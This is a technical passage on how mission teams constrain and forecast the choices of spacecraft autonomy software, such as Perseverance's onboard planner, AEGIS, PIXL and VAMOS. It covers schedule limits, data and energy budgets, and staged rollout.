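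Operators can reconstruct a group decision only if they have the state of each rover, the messages sent between rovers, and a record of which messages arrived and in what order. Three messages can arrive in six different orders, and the leader may assign the work differently if it receives a report of a low battery before a report that another rover is free. A ground copy that runs exactly the same software as each rover could still predict the wrong assignments if it assumes perfect communication.

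The group's overall result may be easier to predict than each rover's movements. If one rover can take over another's work, operators may be able to forecast how much ground the three will cover without knowing which rover will map which part. That forecast would be enough to plan the next task, but not to predict each rover's battery charge.

CADRE had not flown by mid-November 2026, so these questions remain open. JPL's *NASA's Mini Rover Team Is Packed for Lunar Journey* (2025) reports that the three rovers and their base station left to join their lander in February 2025, for a flight planned that year. NASA (2026) reported in August that Intuitive Machines was still assembling the IM-3 mission's lander and had not yet installed or test-fired its engine. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that NASA was targeting a launch in early 2027,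 while Intuitive Machines' chief executive mentioned March or April.

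## How do teams limit what an onboard planner may choose?

A copy of the planner on the ground helps a team predict which schedule the onboard planner will build. The prediction is easier if the team allows fewer schedules.

Suppose a plan has six activities that run one at a time. If the team fixes their order, there is only one possible order, though the start times may vary. If the planner may choose any order, there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720. If the team fixes the order but makes three of the activities optional, each of those three either runs or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 selections. A planner that can both change the order and leave out optional activities has 1,158 schedules to choose from:

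| Optional activities that run | Ways to pick them | Orders for each pick | Schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| One | 3 | 24 | 72 |
| Two | 3 | 120 | 360 |
| Three | 1 | 720 | 720 |

A few rules can eliminate most of these. Suppose the mandatory activities are remote science, a drive and post-drive pictures. Requiring them to run in that order leaves 193 schedules. Making the optional activities wait until after the post-drive pictures reduces that to 16, and giving them separate time windows, one after another, also fixes their order and leaves 8. These counts ignore exact start times and parallel activities, both of which affect the energy forecast.

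### The limits in a Perseverance plan

Perseverance's planners set most of their limits in the program they use to build the plan. Connell and colleagues explain that an execution window can use exact times on Mars or times relative to an event, and can be as long or short as the team likes. The shortest possible window is a "pin", which fixes the start time.

The team can often predict a start time from the window alone. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend training operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as its window allows, even if a later start would save energy. A scientist who needs afternoon light therefore has to set a window that opens in the afternoon.

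A single onboard activity may contain several observations with different windows, which the program has to combine. At first, it kept only the times that all the windows shared. If one observation could run from 11:00 to 13:00 and another from 12:30 to 14:00, the combined window would last only half an hour. The engineers chose this rule because they feared breaking promises to the science teams and losing their trust. But the rule felt "draconian", according to Hazelrig and colleagues, and the teams accepted a looser one that should work 99% of the time.

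Dependencies restrict the order of activities or make one activity conditional on the outcome of another. For example, teams can require the drive to finish, or to finish successfully, before the post-drive pictures start. To keep activities from running at the same time, the ground software gives each one a claim on the equipment it needs. The flight software records these claims in a limited number of resource bits, so engineers had to work out how to fit the much more detailed ground rules into them.

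Cutoffs protect later activities from earlier ones that run long. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes taking pictures before a drive that has a start deadline. If the drive has to start by 13:00 and cleaning up after the pictures takes five minutes, a 12:55 cutoff on the pictures keeps them from delaying the drive past its deadline. Unlike the master sequence's reserved block of time, a cutoff also lets the drive start early if the pictures finish early.

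The planning program also automatically protects activities that need heating and can shift by less than 15 minutes, because a slow warm-up might push them out of their windows. For each one, it adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes up and begins heating sooner. This makes the original activity more likely to run but uses extra energy.

Some hardware cannot tolerate flexible timing. According to Waldram, switching the sample-handling arm's heater on or off puts a load on the arm, which could damage it or make its force readings less accurate. The team therefore requires the rover to stay awake through several activities in a row.

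### Why a drive sol cannot turn into a drilling sol

Each activity in the plan file refers to a command sequence that people wrote on Earth. The planner cannot write new sequences, and the only activities it creates are wakeups, shutdowns and heating. For example, the rover cannot drill unless the team has sent commands for placing its arm on a particular rock, even if it has plenty of time and energy left.

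The planner cannot choose between driving and drilling because the team does not have time to prepare both. Before the planner took over, Waldram's team assured scientists that they would still control what their activities included and when those activities could happen. Other software may choose some details within an activity, such as the path of a drive or the rock that an instrument measures.

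The team's habits narrow the possibilities further. Most of the cameras work only in daylight, and the drivers do not send the rover out at midnight on "blind" drives, in which it does not use its cameras to check its path. Hazelrig and colleagues call such restrictions "cheat codes" because they spare engineers from solving difficult problems that would rarely come up. For instance, if operators promise never to request the worst combinations of heating, the planner does not need to handle them.

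### Releasing the choices in stages

The mission introduced the planner's powers gradually, in an approach that Waldram calls "crawl, walk, run". The crawling stage came before regular use. In July and November 2022, engineers ran plans on a test rover at JPL, including the first drive with the planner in control. Between May and July 2023, they held three trials on Mars:

- In the first, the planner controlled Perseverance for about 30 minutes. It started dummy activities early or late and stopped ones that ran too long, but did not move any mechanisms.
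- The second added radio passes, sleep and heating, still with dummy activities.
- In the third, the planner ran a full sol of real engineering and science.

The team wrote these plans well in advance, so the trials tested the flight software but not the daily planning process. The mission rehearsed that process from August 2 to 14, with realistic shifts and the test rover standing in for Perseverance. More than 150 staff also took a seven-session training course.

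The walking stage began in October 2023. Waldram compares it to an accordion because activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but they kept their order. The flight software could already do more, so the ground software added constraints to every plan to limit it. Some constraints enforced the order and reduced the number of activities running in parallel, while others limited how far an activity could shift. Connell and colleagues say the extra development work was worthwhile because it built trust and let the engineers spread out their testing.

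Managers also agreed beforehand on what might make them return to master sequences. They would accept a 10-hour shift on the first day, but would reconsider if several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours. They would probably also go back at the first sign of odd thermal behavior. For about six months, each team included an "OBP Chair" who specialized in how the onboard planner schedules and carries out activities and could help colleagues used to the old system.

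Operators came to trust the planner as they got used to writing constraints and saw the rover save time and energy. The team then aimed mainly to lift the first stage's restrictions, which had kept it from using many of the planner's abilities. The running stage allowed reordering, longer drives and optional activities. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the operations team had all the capabilities it wanted by May 2024. In the six-activity example, lifting the restrictions would allow as many as 1,158 schedules instead of one order, before windows and dependencies reduced the number.

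Longer drives also made the rover's location harder to forecast. A drive can now start as soon as the motors are warm and continue until a set time of day, unless the battery runs too low first. The team knows the latest time the drive can end, but has to predict how far the rover will get.

### Optional activities

Waldram says optional activities work well for atmospheric observations, which typically run at the same time each day. After one movie of dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them, a scientist wrote that "'optional' is our friend with OBP [the onboard planner]".

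Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting with sol 1319, in which 96% of optional activities ran successfully. Optional activities added about 7.7% to the activities the team had planned directly. By September 25, 2025, the planner had run 11,864 user activities over 656 sols, or about 18 per sol. At that rate, a little more than one optional activity runs successfully per sol, and about one every 19 sols does not.

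A forecaster who expected every optional activity in this sample to run would have been right 96% of the time. That is much better than in the invented four-activity plan, where the battery could rarely support both optional observations. The ground power model's conservative estimates probably help. However, Chien does not break the figure down by activity type or available energy. A team that added many more optional activities could expect a lower percentage to run.

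The percentage also applies to individual activities, not whole sols. If a sol had five optional activities, each with an independent 96% chance of running, all five would run on 82% of such sols.

### Switch groups

A switch group is a set of team-approved versions of an activity, from which the planner must schedule exactly one. *Enabling Limited Resource-Bounded Disjunction in Scheduling* (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a mosaic, a large picture assembled from smaller ones. The rover might take a 1 × 4 mosaic in 100 seconds, a 2 × 4 in 200 or a 4 × 4 in 400. Scientists would prefer the largest, but not if it forced the rover to drop another mandatory activity.

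This is hard for a planner that makes a single pass, because it has to choose a mosaic before it has placed everything else. Leaving the mosaic until last could create gaps in the schedule and would cause problems for any activity that had to wait for it.

One solution Agrawal and colleagues tested was a "guard", a limit calculated on the ground before uplink. They first build a schedule using the smallest mosaic and expected durations. A larger mosaic must then finish by the time the smallest would have finished, so that it does not take time from later work. If the smallest would run from 12:00:00 to 12:01:40, the 4 × 4 version has to start by 11:55:00, so it can run only if the rover is at least five minutes ahead of schedule.

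A second guard reserves energy. Let E₁ be the battery's predicted energy when the planner has placed every activity up to and including the smallest mosaic, and E₂ the energy when it has placed the rest. The remaining activities need E₁ − E₂. The planner may use a larger mosaic only if the predicted energy afterward is at least

minimum handover energy + (E₁ − E₂).

For example, if the minimum is 1,200 watt-hours and the remaining activities need 150, the battery must still have 1,350. Agrawal and colleagues call this the Sol Wide guard. Their Fixed Point guard instead checks the battery's energy at the time when the smallest mosaic was due to finish. The Fixed Point guard rejected more of the larger mosaics because, when activities finish early, the rover has done more work by that time and used more energy.

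Another solution needs no guards. Shortly before the smallest mosaic is due, the planner tries to build a schedule with the largest one. If that schedule leaves out a mandatory activity, the planner tries again with the next largest mosaic. A ground team would find this harder to forecast because it would have to simulate each attempt, whereas a time guard gives it a simple threshold before the sol begins.

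Agrawal and colleagues compared these methods using a ground copy of the planner. They made 80 plans from eight types of sol, each with one activity that could run at its normal length, twice that or four times that. They simulated each plan 20 times with random durations:

| How the planner picks a version | Mandatory activities lost |
|---|---|
| Always the longest | 1 every 4 sols |
| Always the middle one | 1 every 14 sols |
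| Sol Wide guard with a looser time limit | 1 every 10 sols |
| Fixed Point guard with a looser time limit | 1 every 25 sols |
| Either guard with the original time limit | None |
| Repeated attempts, keeping the shortest version once it is about to start | None |

The looser time limit came from scheduling the shortest version of an activity as late as possible, which gave the longer versions more time to finish. But a longer version could take time from another activity with a narrow window. Under this limit, starting with a fuller battery sometimes made the result worse, because the extra energy allowed a longer version that displaced a mandatory activity.

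Of the methods that lost nothing, the Sol Wide guard and one form of repeated attempts came closest to a planner that knew every duration in advance. But the simulations left out overruns and included only one switch group per plan.

### Features left switched off

Perseverance's flight software includes switch groups, but Waldram says the mission has not used them and will not. It also left off several other features, including:

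- preferred start times within a window
- activities that expand to fill spare time
- pausing an activity for a radio pass
- dependencies that combine several conditions with "and" and "or"
- choosing activities to make the best use of data storage

The reasons for leaving features out varied, but in each case the benefit to operations did not justify the work of testing the feature and developing procedures for it. Hazelrig and colleagues ranked possible features by how much time and energy they would save and how much science they would add. Automatic wakeups and shutdowns ranked first. Reordering was sixth and optional activities seventh, and both went into use. Preferred times were eighth, switch groups 11th and expanding activities 12th.

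Leaving these features off makes forecasting easier. Adding one three-version switch group would increase the eight selections in the earlier example to 24. Without preferred times, operators can keep their simple rule that activities usually start as early as allowed. Neither account says the mission rejected the features because they were unpredictable, though Connell and colleagues warn that extra capabilities can make software worse by increasing the mental load on operators.

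The team can get some of the benefit of a switch group by making a small mosaic mandatory and the other pictures optional. The rover might take the extra pictures later, in different light, but the planner would need no new abilities.

### VAMOS and its ground-prepared blocks

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed VAMOS, an experiment in which the satellite BIROS would choose among pieces of a schedule prepared on the ground. BIROS looked for fires and other hot spots on Earth. *Onboard Planning and Scheduling Autonomy within the Scope of the FireBird Mission* (Lenzen, Wörle and colleagues, 2014) explains that ground planners had to leave margins because they could not fully predict the satellite's resources. Responding to an event also took at least two radio contacts, one to receive the data and one to send new commands.

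*Ground Assisted Onboard Planning Autonomy with VAMOS* (Wörle and Lenzen, 2013) describes a method in which the ground system divides the schedule into blocks. It sends each block with a threshold for each of certain telemetry readings and a time to check them, about a second before the block starts. The satellite runs the block only if every reading is within its limit at that time.

The ground team does the difficult part, which is setting thresholds that protect later work. Suppose a recorder is forecast to be 50% full when the satellite checks it. The block would add 10 percentage points and a more important observation later would add 25, bringing the recorder to 85% and leaving 15% free. The team adds those 15 points to the 50% forecast to get a threshold of 65%. If the satellite finds the recorder 65% full or less, it can run the block and still have room for the later observation.

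The threshold stays correct even if the forecast is wrong, because it depends only on what the satellite still has to do. With a forecast of 40% instead of 50%, the free space would be 25%, and the threshold would again be 65%. The ground team therefore doesn't need to know which blocks will run to be sure that they won't fill the recorder, as long as its estimates of their data volumes are right.

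A second part of VAMOS would have let the satellite create new blocks. If it detected a fire, it would fill in a command template with the time and viewing angle for another picture. DLR planned to have the software at first only log what it would have done, so that engineers could compare its choices with those of the ground planning system.

BIROS launched in 2016, according to Hoffmann, Terzibaschian and colleagues, but VAMOS never became operational. DLR's *Mission Planning Technology* attributes this to problems with the spacecraft and names an experiment on another mission, SeRANIS, as the next step. VAMOS therefore shows how such limits can work in principle, but there is no evidence from it of how well they work in orbit.

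### Contingency plans and policies computed in advance

NASA's SHERPA software also prepares alternatives in advance, but so far it has mainly been used to help people plan. *SHERPA* (Balaban, Booth and colleagues, 2025) describes the software's use for VIPER, a rover that will look for water and other volatile substances near a pole of the Moon. The software simulates many possible missions with random variations and builds a main plan from the parts that score best. It then looks for the points where the mission is most at risk and adds a contingency branch for each. Mission planners can change the conditions for switching to a branch.

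People will drive VIPER from Earth, and the rover will have only limited autonomy, so an onboard planner will not choose among these branches. The VIPER team used SHERPA to choose among 88 possible landing sites and to test design options, such as using two solar panels instead of three. The rover had not flown when the paper appeared.

A newer part of the project, Robust Precomputed Autonomy, is intended for use on spacecraft. Engineers calculate a policy, which assigns an action to every state the spacecraft might be in, and turn it into what is essentially a lookup table. The spacecraft looks up its current state and takes the listed action. This needs very little computing power, and engineers can check the table thoroughly before launch. But the table can grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 states and 20 produce more than a million.

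With such a table, operators know exactly how the spacecraft will respond to a given state, but they still have to predict which states will occur. The software may have only an uncertain estimate of the spacecraft's state. In that case, the policy selects an action based on a "belief", a set of probabilities for the possible states, so operators also have to predict the measurements used to calculate those probabilities.

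Balaban's team first applied the method to the life-detection instruments of Enceladus Orbilander, a proposed mission to one of Saturn's moons. In test scenarios, the policy was more accurate than the mission's baseline procedure and made more efficient use of samples. The designs have very different records:

| Design | What people prepare | What the software chooses | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
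| Perseverance's planner | Activities and limits | Times, order and which optional activities run | On Mars since October 2023 |
| Switch groups | Versions of an activity | One version | Simulated, then left off in flight |
| VAMOS | Blocks and thresholds | Which blocks run | Never operational |
| SHERPA for VIPER | Goals, models and preferences | Main plan and branches, for people to review | On the ground |
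| Robust Precomputed Autonomy | Models used to compute a policy | The action listed for the current state | Test scenarios |

### When approved parts combine badly

A team can approve every activity in a plan and still get a bad combination. In the switch-group simulations, every version of an activity was acceptable, but a planner that always chose the longest one lost a mandatory activity every four sols. Remote Agent's planner showed a similar weakness in tests.

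VAMOS could also have lost an important observation even if each of its choices was reasonable. Suppose the satellite has 35 units of free storage and a medium-priority observation later in the day needs 20. A low-priority block that needs 10 can run first and still leave enough room. But if the satellite then detects a fire and takes a high-priority picture that needs 15, only 10 units are left and the medium-priority observation cannot run. It would have fitted if only one of the other two had run. Wörle and Lenzen accept this as an inevitable drawback of letting new events create high-priority work.

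Chien acknowledges that Perseverance's planner can produce highly variable outcomes, because it reschedules often and each rescheduling can change the rest of the sol. Engineers cannot test every way a sol could unfold.

They can, however, forbid combinations they know are harmful and reserve resources for the most important work. In the simulations, the guards with the original time limit did this without losing any mandatory activities. Perseverance's team can also catch some bad combinations by simulating a plan before sending it. If one gets through, the command sequences have their own checks, and the flight software can block conflicting commands or respond to a fault.

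By September 25, 2025, the planner had completed 10,688 scheduling runs, and no anomaly had forced the team to return to master sequences. This suggests that bad combinations of activities seldom do serious harm under Perseverance's limits, but it doesn't show that the same activities would be safe under looser limits, because the team never gave the planner that much freedom.

The limits can also contain mistakes. Waldram says an incorrect ground rule about which activities could run in parallel contributed to problems with the planner. The team found far more of the problems on the ground, including in simulations of finished plans, than on Mars.

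## How are power and data forecast when a spacecraft picks its own observations?

Perseverance's planner schedules activities whose resource use people have already estimated. Other software picks what to observe, and people on Earth have to budget time, energy and data for those observations without knowing whether the software will find anything worth measuring.

The main method is to fix the energy and memory an observation will use in advance and let the spacecraft choose only the target. With the same camera settings, a picture of one rock takes about as much energy and memory as a picture of the rock beside it, so the team can forecast both without predicting which rock the spacecraft will choose.

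### AEGIS on three rovers

AEGIS, the program that picks targets for rover instruments, starts with an image from a navigation camera. It traces edges in the image to find rocks, measures their size, brightness and shape, and discards unsuitable ones. It then ranks the rest by criteria that scientists have sent, and the rover points an instrument with a narrower field of view at the top-ranked rock.

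*AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, by Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, describes how operators limited the time and data used by each run on Opportunity. They set a maximum duration for the run or a clock time by which it had to end, and AEGIS stopped searching as the deadline approached. Operators could therefore schedule runs around radio passes and shutdowns. They also specified the follow-up observation beforehand, including the camera filters and image compression. When data volume was tight, they could use fewer filters and compress the images more.

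The team reserved power, time and memory for every run, even though AEGIS might find no suitable rock. An earlier version could wait until it found a target before reserving them, but it relied on an onboard planner that needed too much computing power for Opportunity.

Estlin's team list 16 runs on Mars, and AEGIS found possible targets in 13 of them. It found none in two sandy scenes and reached its time limit in another run, so the rover used less power and data in those three runs than the team had set aside. In three of the 13, its top choice was wheel tracks, part of the rover's cabling or something near the horizon, rather than a rock. A follow-up picture of wheel tracks uses as much power and data as a picture of a good rock, though it may have little scientific value.

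On Curiosity, AEGIS aims the laser of an instrument called ChemCam, which vaporizes tiny spots of rock up to seven meters away to determine their composition. Before AEGIS reached the rover, *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2014) explained that the ground team would set the number of targets for each run, typically three to five. If ChemCam measures a 3 × 3 grid on each target, three targets require 27 points and five require 45. The team therefore knows the maximum number of measurements before the rover takes the first image.

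The search is harder to forecast than the measurements. According to JPL, a full run takes 150 to 450 seconds on the rover's processor, and the time grows almost in proportion to the number of targets AEGIS finds. A rocky scene can therefore take five minutes longer than a nearly empty one. AEGIS can also correct the aim at a small target that people have already picked, such as a mineral vein. Francis, Estlin and colleagues report in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* that this adds only 90 to 100 seconds, a much narrower range.

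Perseverance uses AEGIS to aim a similar instrument, SuperCam, usually after drives. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the laser typically fires 300 times per target. If AEGIS selects no target, the rover skips the observation. This happened once when the Sun was in the navigation image and AEGIS could not estimate distances well enough. The rover still used time and energy on the search.

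The science team includes AEGIS in most plans with a drive unless energy is very limited. During one 83-sol campaign, it was in 45 of 48 plans and picked 56 of the 112 targets that SuperCam measured with its laser. By May 11, 2026, JPL had counted 596 targets selected by AEGIS on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance.

### PIXL's allowance for longer measurements

PIXL, an X-ray instrument at the end of Perseverance's arm, makes many small choices during one observation. It scans a patch of rock point by point, usually overnight, and measures each point for about 10 seconds. A common scan measures 2,337 points in an area of 5 by 7 millimeters and takes about 10 hours. Longer measurements would be more precise, but there isn't time to make them at every point.

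Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover*, describe how the instrument picks the points that deserve more time. After each measurement, the software reduces the X-ray spectrum to 22 numbers, most of which stand for the strength of one chemical element. It compares this list, **p**, with a rule, **r**, which is another list of 22 numbers. The rule triggers a longer measurement if

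(**r** · **p**) / (|**r**| |**p**|) > β

where β is a threshold set by the team. The left side is close to 1 when the two lists have nearly the same proportions. The software can hold up to 32 rules for different minerals.

When PIXL triggers a longer measurement at a point, it typically adds 30 seconds to the usual 10, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. The team usually allows up to 45 triggers per scan, adding at most 22.5 minutes, so the team can budget the scan without knowing which minerals PIXL will find.

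The number of triggers varies widely from rock to rock:

| Sol | Longer measurements allowed | Longer measurements made |
|---|---|---|
| 567 | 150 | 1 |
| 573 | 100 | 100 |
| 811 | 90 | 88 |
| 851 | 45 | 18 |
| 865 | 45 | 45 |

Lawson and colleagues list 39 scans with such an allowance between sols 450 and 921. PIXL used the whole allowance in 20 of them, and about two-thirds of the combined allowance across all 39. On sol 847, PIXL began using new rules sent by the team. From then on, it used its whole allowance in 10 of 12 scans, compared with 10 of 27 before. The rocks changed as well as the rules, so the past rate of triggers was a poor predictor of the next scan, but PIXL never exceeded its allowance.

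A fixed allowance can also run out too soon. On sol 865, PIXL used the last of its 45 longer measurements about halfway through the scan. Simulations show that three later points, rich in zirconium, would have triggered a rule if any of the allowance had remained. PIXL has to decide at each point without knowing what comes next. AEGIS avoids this problem within a single image by ranking all the candidates before the rover measures any of them. False alarms make the problem worse because they also use up the allowance.

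The team can reconstruct PIXL's choices exactly. When Lawson and colleagues ran the flight code on the ground, using the same rules and spectra from Mars, it triggered at the same points as the instrument had. They also use this ground copy to try new rules on old scans, but it can't forecast the triggers in a rock PIXL hasn't scanned yet.

### A data budget for uncertain events

If a team doesn't want to strictly limit the number of observations, it can estimate how much data those observations are likely to produce. Suppose a spacecraft will have 20 opportunities to detect something interesting, and each has a 10% chance of triggering an observation that produces 50 megabits (50 million bits) of data. On average, two observations will run and produce 100 megabits, but the total could reach 1,000 megabits if all 20 run.

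If the opportunities are independent, the chance of exactly *k* observations is

P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* opportunities from 20. Adding these chances shows how often a given reserve would be enough:

| Data reserved | Observations covered | Chance that this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits | 2 | 67.7% |
| 200 megabits | 4 | 95.7% |
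| 250 megabits | 5 | 98.9% |
| 300 megabits | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 megabits | 20 | 100% |

A team that reserved only the average would run short about a third of the time. A reserve of 300 megabits covers the need more than 99% of the time and leaves 700 megabits more for other work than a worst-case reserve would.

This saving depends on independence, which means that one detection does not make another more likely. Real events often cluster. A dust storm may appear in every image taken that afternoon, and a rock with one grain of an unusual mineral may contain hundreds. In the next table, each opportunity still has a 10% chance of triggering, but some of them trigger together:

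| How the 20 opportunities behave | Average data | Chance of exceeding 300 megabits | Reserve needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 100 megabits | 0.2% | 300 megabits |
| In four groups of five | 100 megabits | 5.2% | 500 megabits |
| All together | 100 megabits | 10% | 1,000 megabits |

In the last case, the spacecraft produces either no data or 1,000 megabits, so a reserve of 300 megabits is always wrong.

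The 10% estimate may also be wrong. If the true chance is 20% and the events are independent, the spacecraft exceeds 300 megabits 8.7% of the time. PIXL's record shows that such rates are hard to estimate even after an instrument has scanned dozens of rocks.

A limit of six observations would guarantee that the data never exceeded 300 megabits, whether or not the events were clustered. The limit would block only about one triggered observation in 700 if the events were independent, but 14 of 20 if all 20 triggered together.

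### When there is more data than expected

A spacecraft can tolerate an underestimate if it has a sensible way to deal with the excess, such as sending the most important data first. Suppose 12 observations run in the example above and produce 600 megabits when the team has reserved 300. If the spacecraft sorts its data by priority, as Perseverance does, the least important 300 megabits wait for a later radio pass. The forecast then has to be accurate mainly for the data people need before making the next plan.

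Data waiting to be downloaded take up memory, so the spacecraft may have to delete some. *Ground and Onboard Decision-Making on Satellite Data Downloads* (Maillard, Pralet and colleagues, 2015) studies Earth satellites that handle this with a priority rule. If a new image would overfill the memory, the satellite takes it only if deleting lower-priority images would free enough space. Operators can therefore be sure that the memory won't overflow, but the satellite may delete a low-priority image before downloading it.

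Another option is to send a summary of each observation, so the team would learn something about every event even on the worst day. If each 50-megabit observation has a 5-megabit summary, all 20 summaries fit into 100 megabits. A 300-megabit reserve then also has room for four complete observations, each of which needs 45 megabits beyond its summary.

*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, applies this idea to an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. The spacecraft keeps detailed readings of charged particles when the planet's magnetic surroundings are active, and coarser averages when they are quiet. In another scenario, it records detailed data while watching for a rare magnetic event and discards the recording if it finds none. This reduces the data sent to Earth, but the spacecraft still needs enough memory for the temporary recording. Scientists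 also can't search the discarded data for events that the software missed.

Before sending goals to this spacecraft, the ground team would simulate many possible outcomes and group the similar ones. Operators would then study the groups that came close to a limit, such as memory capacity, and change the goals if necessary. Perseverance's team planned a similar simulation but gave it up. The method might be more useful near Triton, where the spacecraft could respond to a single detection by replacing part of a planned map with pictures of an erupting plume.

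### Download schedules that change in orbit

Even when people choose every target, they may not know how much data each observation will produce. The satellites in Maillard and colleagues' work compress each image before storing it, and cloudy scenes compress much more than clear ones, so the size of an image is known only after the satellite records it.

A ground team can plan its downloads safely by assuming that every image has its maximum size, but this wastes radio time. In the simulations, actual sizes ranged from a quarter of the maximum to the maximum itself. If all sizes in that range were equally likely, the average image would be 62.5% of the maximum size, and a plan based on the maximum would leave more than a third of the booked download time unused. A satellite that planned everything itself could fill that time, but its users would not know when to expect their images.

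Maillard and colleagues divide the work between the ground and the satellite. The ground plan uses the maximum size for high-priority images and the expected size for the rest. For each high-priority image, the user can choose guaranteed delivery either during a particular radio contact or no later than that contact. Low-priority images have no delivery guarantee.

The ground software builds the plan with Pralet and Verfaillie's extension of the simple temporal network, which lets the time between two events depend on when the first one happens. The plan needs this because the download rate changes with the satellite's distance from the ground station, so the time a download takes depends on when it starts.

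The ground also calculates the latest time at which each high-priority download can start. For example, suppose a contact lasts 10 minutes and a high-priority image could take up to four minutes to send. Its download must start by minute 6. At minute 3, the satellite has a chance to send a low-priority image first:

- If the low-priority image takes two and a half minutes, it ends at 5:30, so the satellite can send it.
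- If it takes three and a half minutes, it ends at 6:30, which seems too late. The satellite then checks the actual size of the high-priority image. If that image needs only three minutes, it can start as late as minute 7, so both fit.
- If the high-priority image really does need four minutes, the low-priority image has to wait.

The team tested the method on two simulated days, each with 1,364 images and 15 random sets of image sizes. The first day had 23 ground stations and the second had three. The method met every commitment on high-priority images. A simpler method, which dropped a download only when it became physically impossible, lost an average of 11 high-priority images on the first day and two on the second.

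With three stations, the satellite on average added 309 low-priority downloads to the ground plan, dropped 64 and moved 162 to an earlier contact. With that many changes among 1,117 low-priority images, a forecast for any one of them would have been unreliable. The high-priority downloads all stayed in their planned contacts.

The guarantee holds only if the maximum sizes are correct. The tests were simulations for the early design of future satellites. *An Autonomous Mission Controller for Earth Observing Satellites* (Pralet, Lesire and Jaubert, 2019) describes a later design that also lets the satellite respond to urgent requests and late cloud forecasts.

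### Energy for unscheduled observations

The same observation can use very different amounts of energy at different times. Suppose a rover's software may trigger a 15-minute follow-up with a camera that draws 20 watts, which uses 5 watt-hours. If the camera is cold, heating it takes another 20 watt-hours. If the rover would otherwise be asleep, keeping its computer awake for 25 minutes at 60 watts takes 25 watt-hours more.

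| State of the rover | Energy for one follow-up | Follow-ups possible with 120 watt-hours to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, camera warm | 5 Wh | 24 |
| Awake, camera cold | 25 Wh | 4 |
| Asleep, camera cold | 50 Wh | 2 |

The figures in the last column are based on the rover being in the same state before each follow-up. In practice, a second follow-up soon after the first would use less energy because the camera would still be warm.

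The team can forecast AEGIS's energy use fairly well, partly because it decides when AEGIS runs and so knows roughly how warm the instrument will be and whether the rover will already be awake. If an event could trigger an observation at any hour, the team would have to budget energy for the coldest permitted hour or restrict the hours. Gaines notes that Perseverance's planner has to allow for times when a device needs no heating and times when it is too cold to be heated enough. In the second case, the rover could not make the observation however much energy it had.

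A spacecraft that has to turn its whole body to see a target also needs energy for the turn, or slew, which may point its solar panels away from the Sun. Panels that produce 200 watts when they face the Sun produce only about 100 when tilted by 60 degrees. Half an hour at that angle reduces the energy collected by 50 watt-hours, perhaps more than the observation itself uses. Operators don't know the angle before the software picks a target, but they can limit it and plan for the largest turn they allow.

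A minimum battery charge keeps such choices within the budget if the software, like Perseverance's planner, rejects anything that would take the forecast charge below it. In the example, if the minimum at handover is 1,200 watt-hours and the current forecast is 1,320, the rover can accept two follow-ups at 50 watt-hours each but must reject a third. If the energy model is accurate, the team knows the lowest charge to expect even if it doesn't know what the rover will observe.

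As with PIXL's allowance, early events may use energy that a better one later would have needed. Operators can hold some back for high-priority events, but Chien points out that Perseverance can't always carry saved energy over to later sols because its battery has limited capacity. If the expected events never happen, the reserve may be wasted unless the rover has something else to do that sol, such as an optional activity.

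### Swift's automatic slews

For most of its time in orbit, the Swift observatory followed a planned schedule that unpredictable events could interrupt. NASA built it to study gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes of high-energy radiation from the distant universe. *Farewell Swift* (Smith, 2026) reports that the 22-year-old mission ended on November 4, 2026, when the telescope reentered the atmosphere after a failed attempt to raise its orbit.

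People on the ground scheduled Swift's ordinary observations, which the mission called pre-planned targets, while the spacecraft's Burst Alert Telescope kept watching a large part of the sky. According to NASA's *The Figure of Merit*, when the telescope detected a burst, it calculated the burst's position and sent an alert to the ground through a relay satellite. A program called the Figure of Merit then compared the value of the new target with that of the current observation. If the burst was worth the interruption, the program requested that the spacecraft turn toward it.

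Operators could predict Swift's response to a burst better than they could predict the burst itself. In NASA's typical timeline, Swift's optical and ultraviolet telescope finishes its first set of exposures after two hours. Swift passes over a ground station 1.5 to 3 hours after the burst, when it sends down all the burst data and returns to its pre-planned schedule. Operators could therefore use the schedule to forecast what Swift would do without a burst, and the standard response to estimate roughly how long an interruption would last.

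Suppose Swift responded to 100 bursts a year, arriving at random, and each response took two hours. The responses would take up 200 hours, or 2.3% of the year, but at least one would occur on 24% of days and in 85% of weeks. A yearly forecast of observing time could be very accurate even though most weekly schedules would change.

Managers had more control over interruptions that people requested. For the first year, NASA's *Policies for Swift Scientific Operation During Year 1* expected no more than six of these "targets of opportunity" and required the mission's lead scientist to approve each one. Nobody could approve bursts in advance, so the team had to rely on the Figure of Merit's rules.

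### Dynamic Targeting

JPL's Dynamic Targeting similarly has an Earth-observing satellite analyze its own data to decide where to point next. Earth Observing One chose follow-up images for a later pass, but a satellite that reacts within the same pass must finish the analysis and the turn before the target goes out of view. Operators can budget for that sequence as they do for AEGIS, with a time limit for the analysis, a maximum turn and a fixed number of images.

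Chien includes Dynamic Targeting in FAME, a demonstration of cooperation among spacecraft that began flying in fall 2024. JPL planned for it to last three years and involve up to 50 spacecraft and other assets. Chien's 2025 overview describes the methods but gives no figures for the power or data they used, so it doesn't show how well operators could forecast either.

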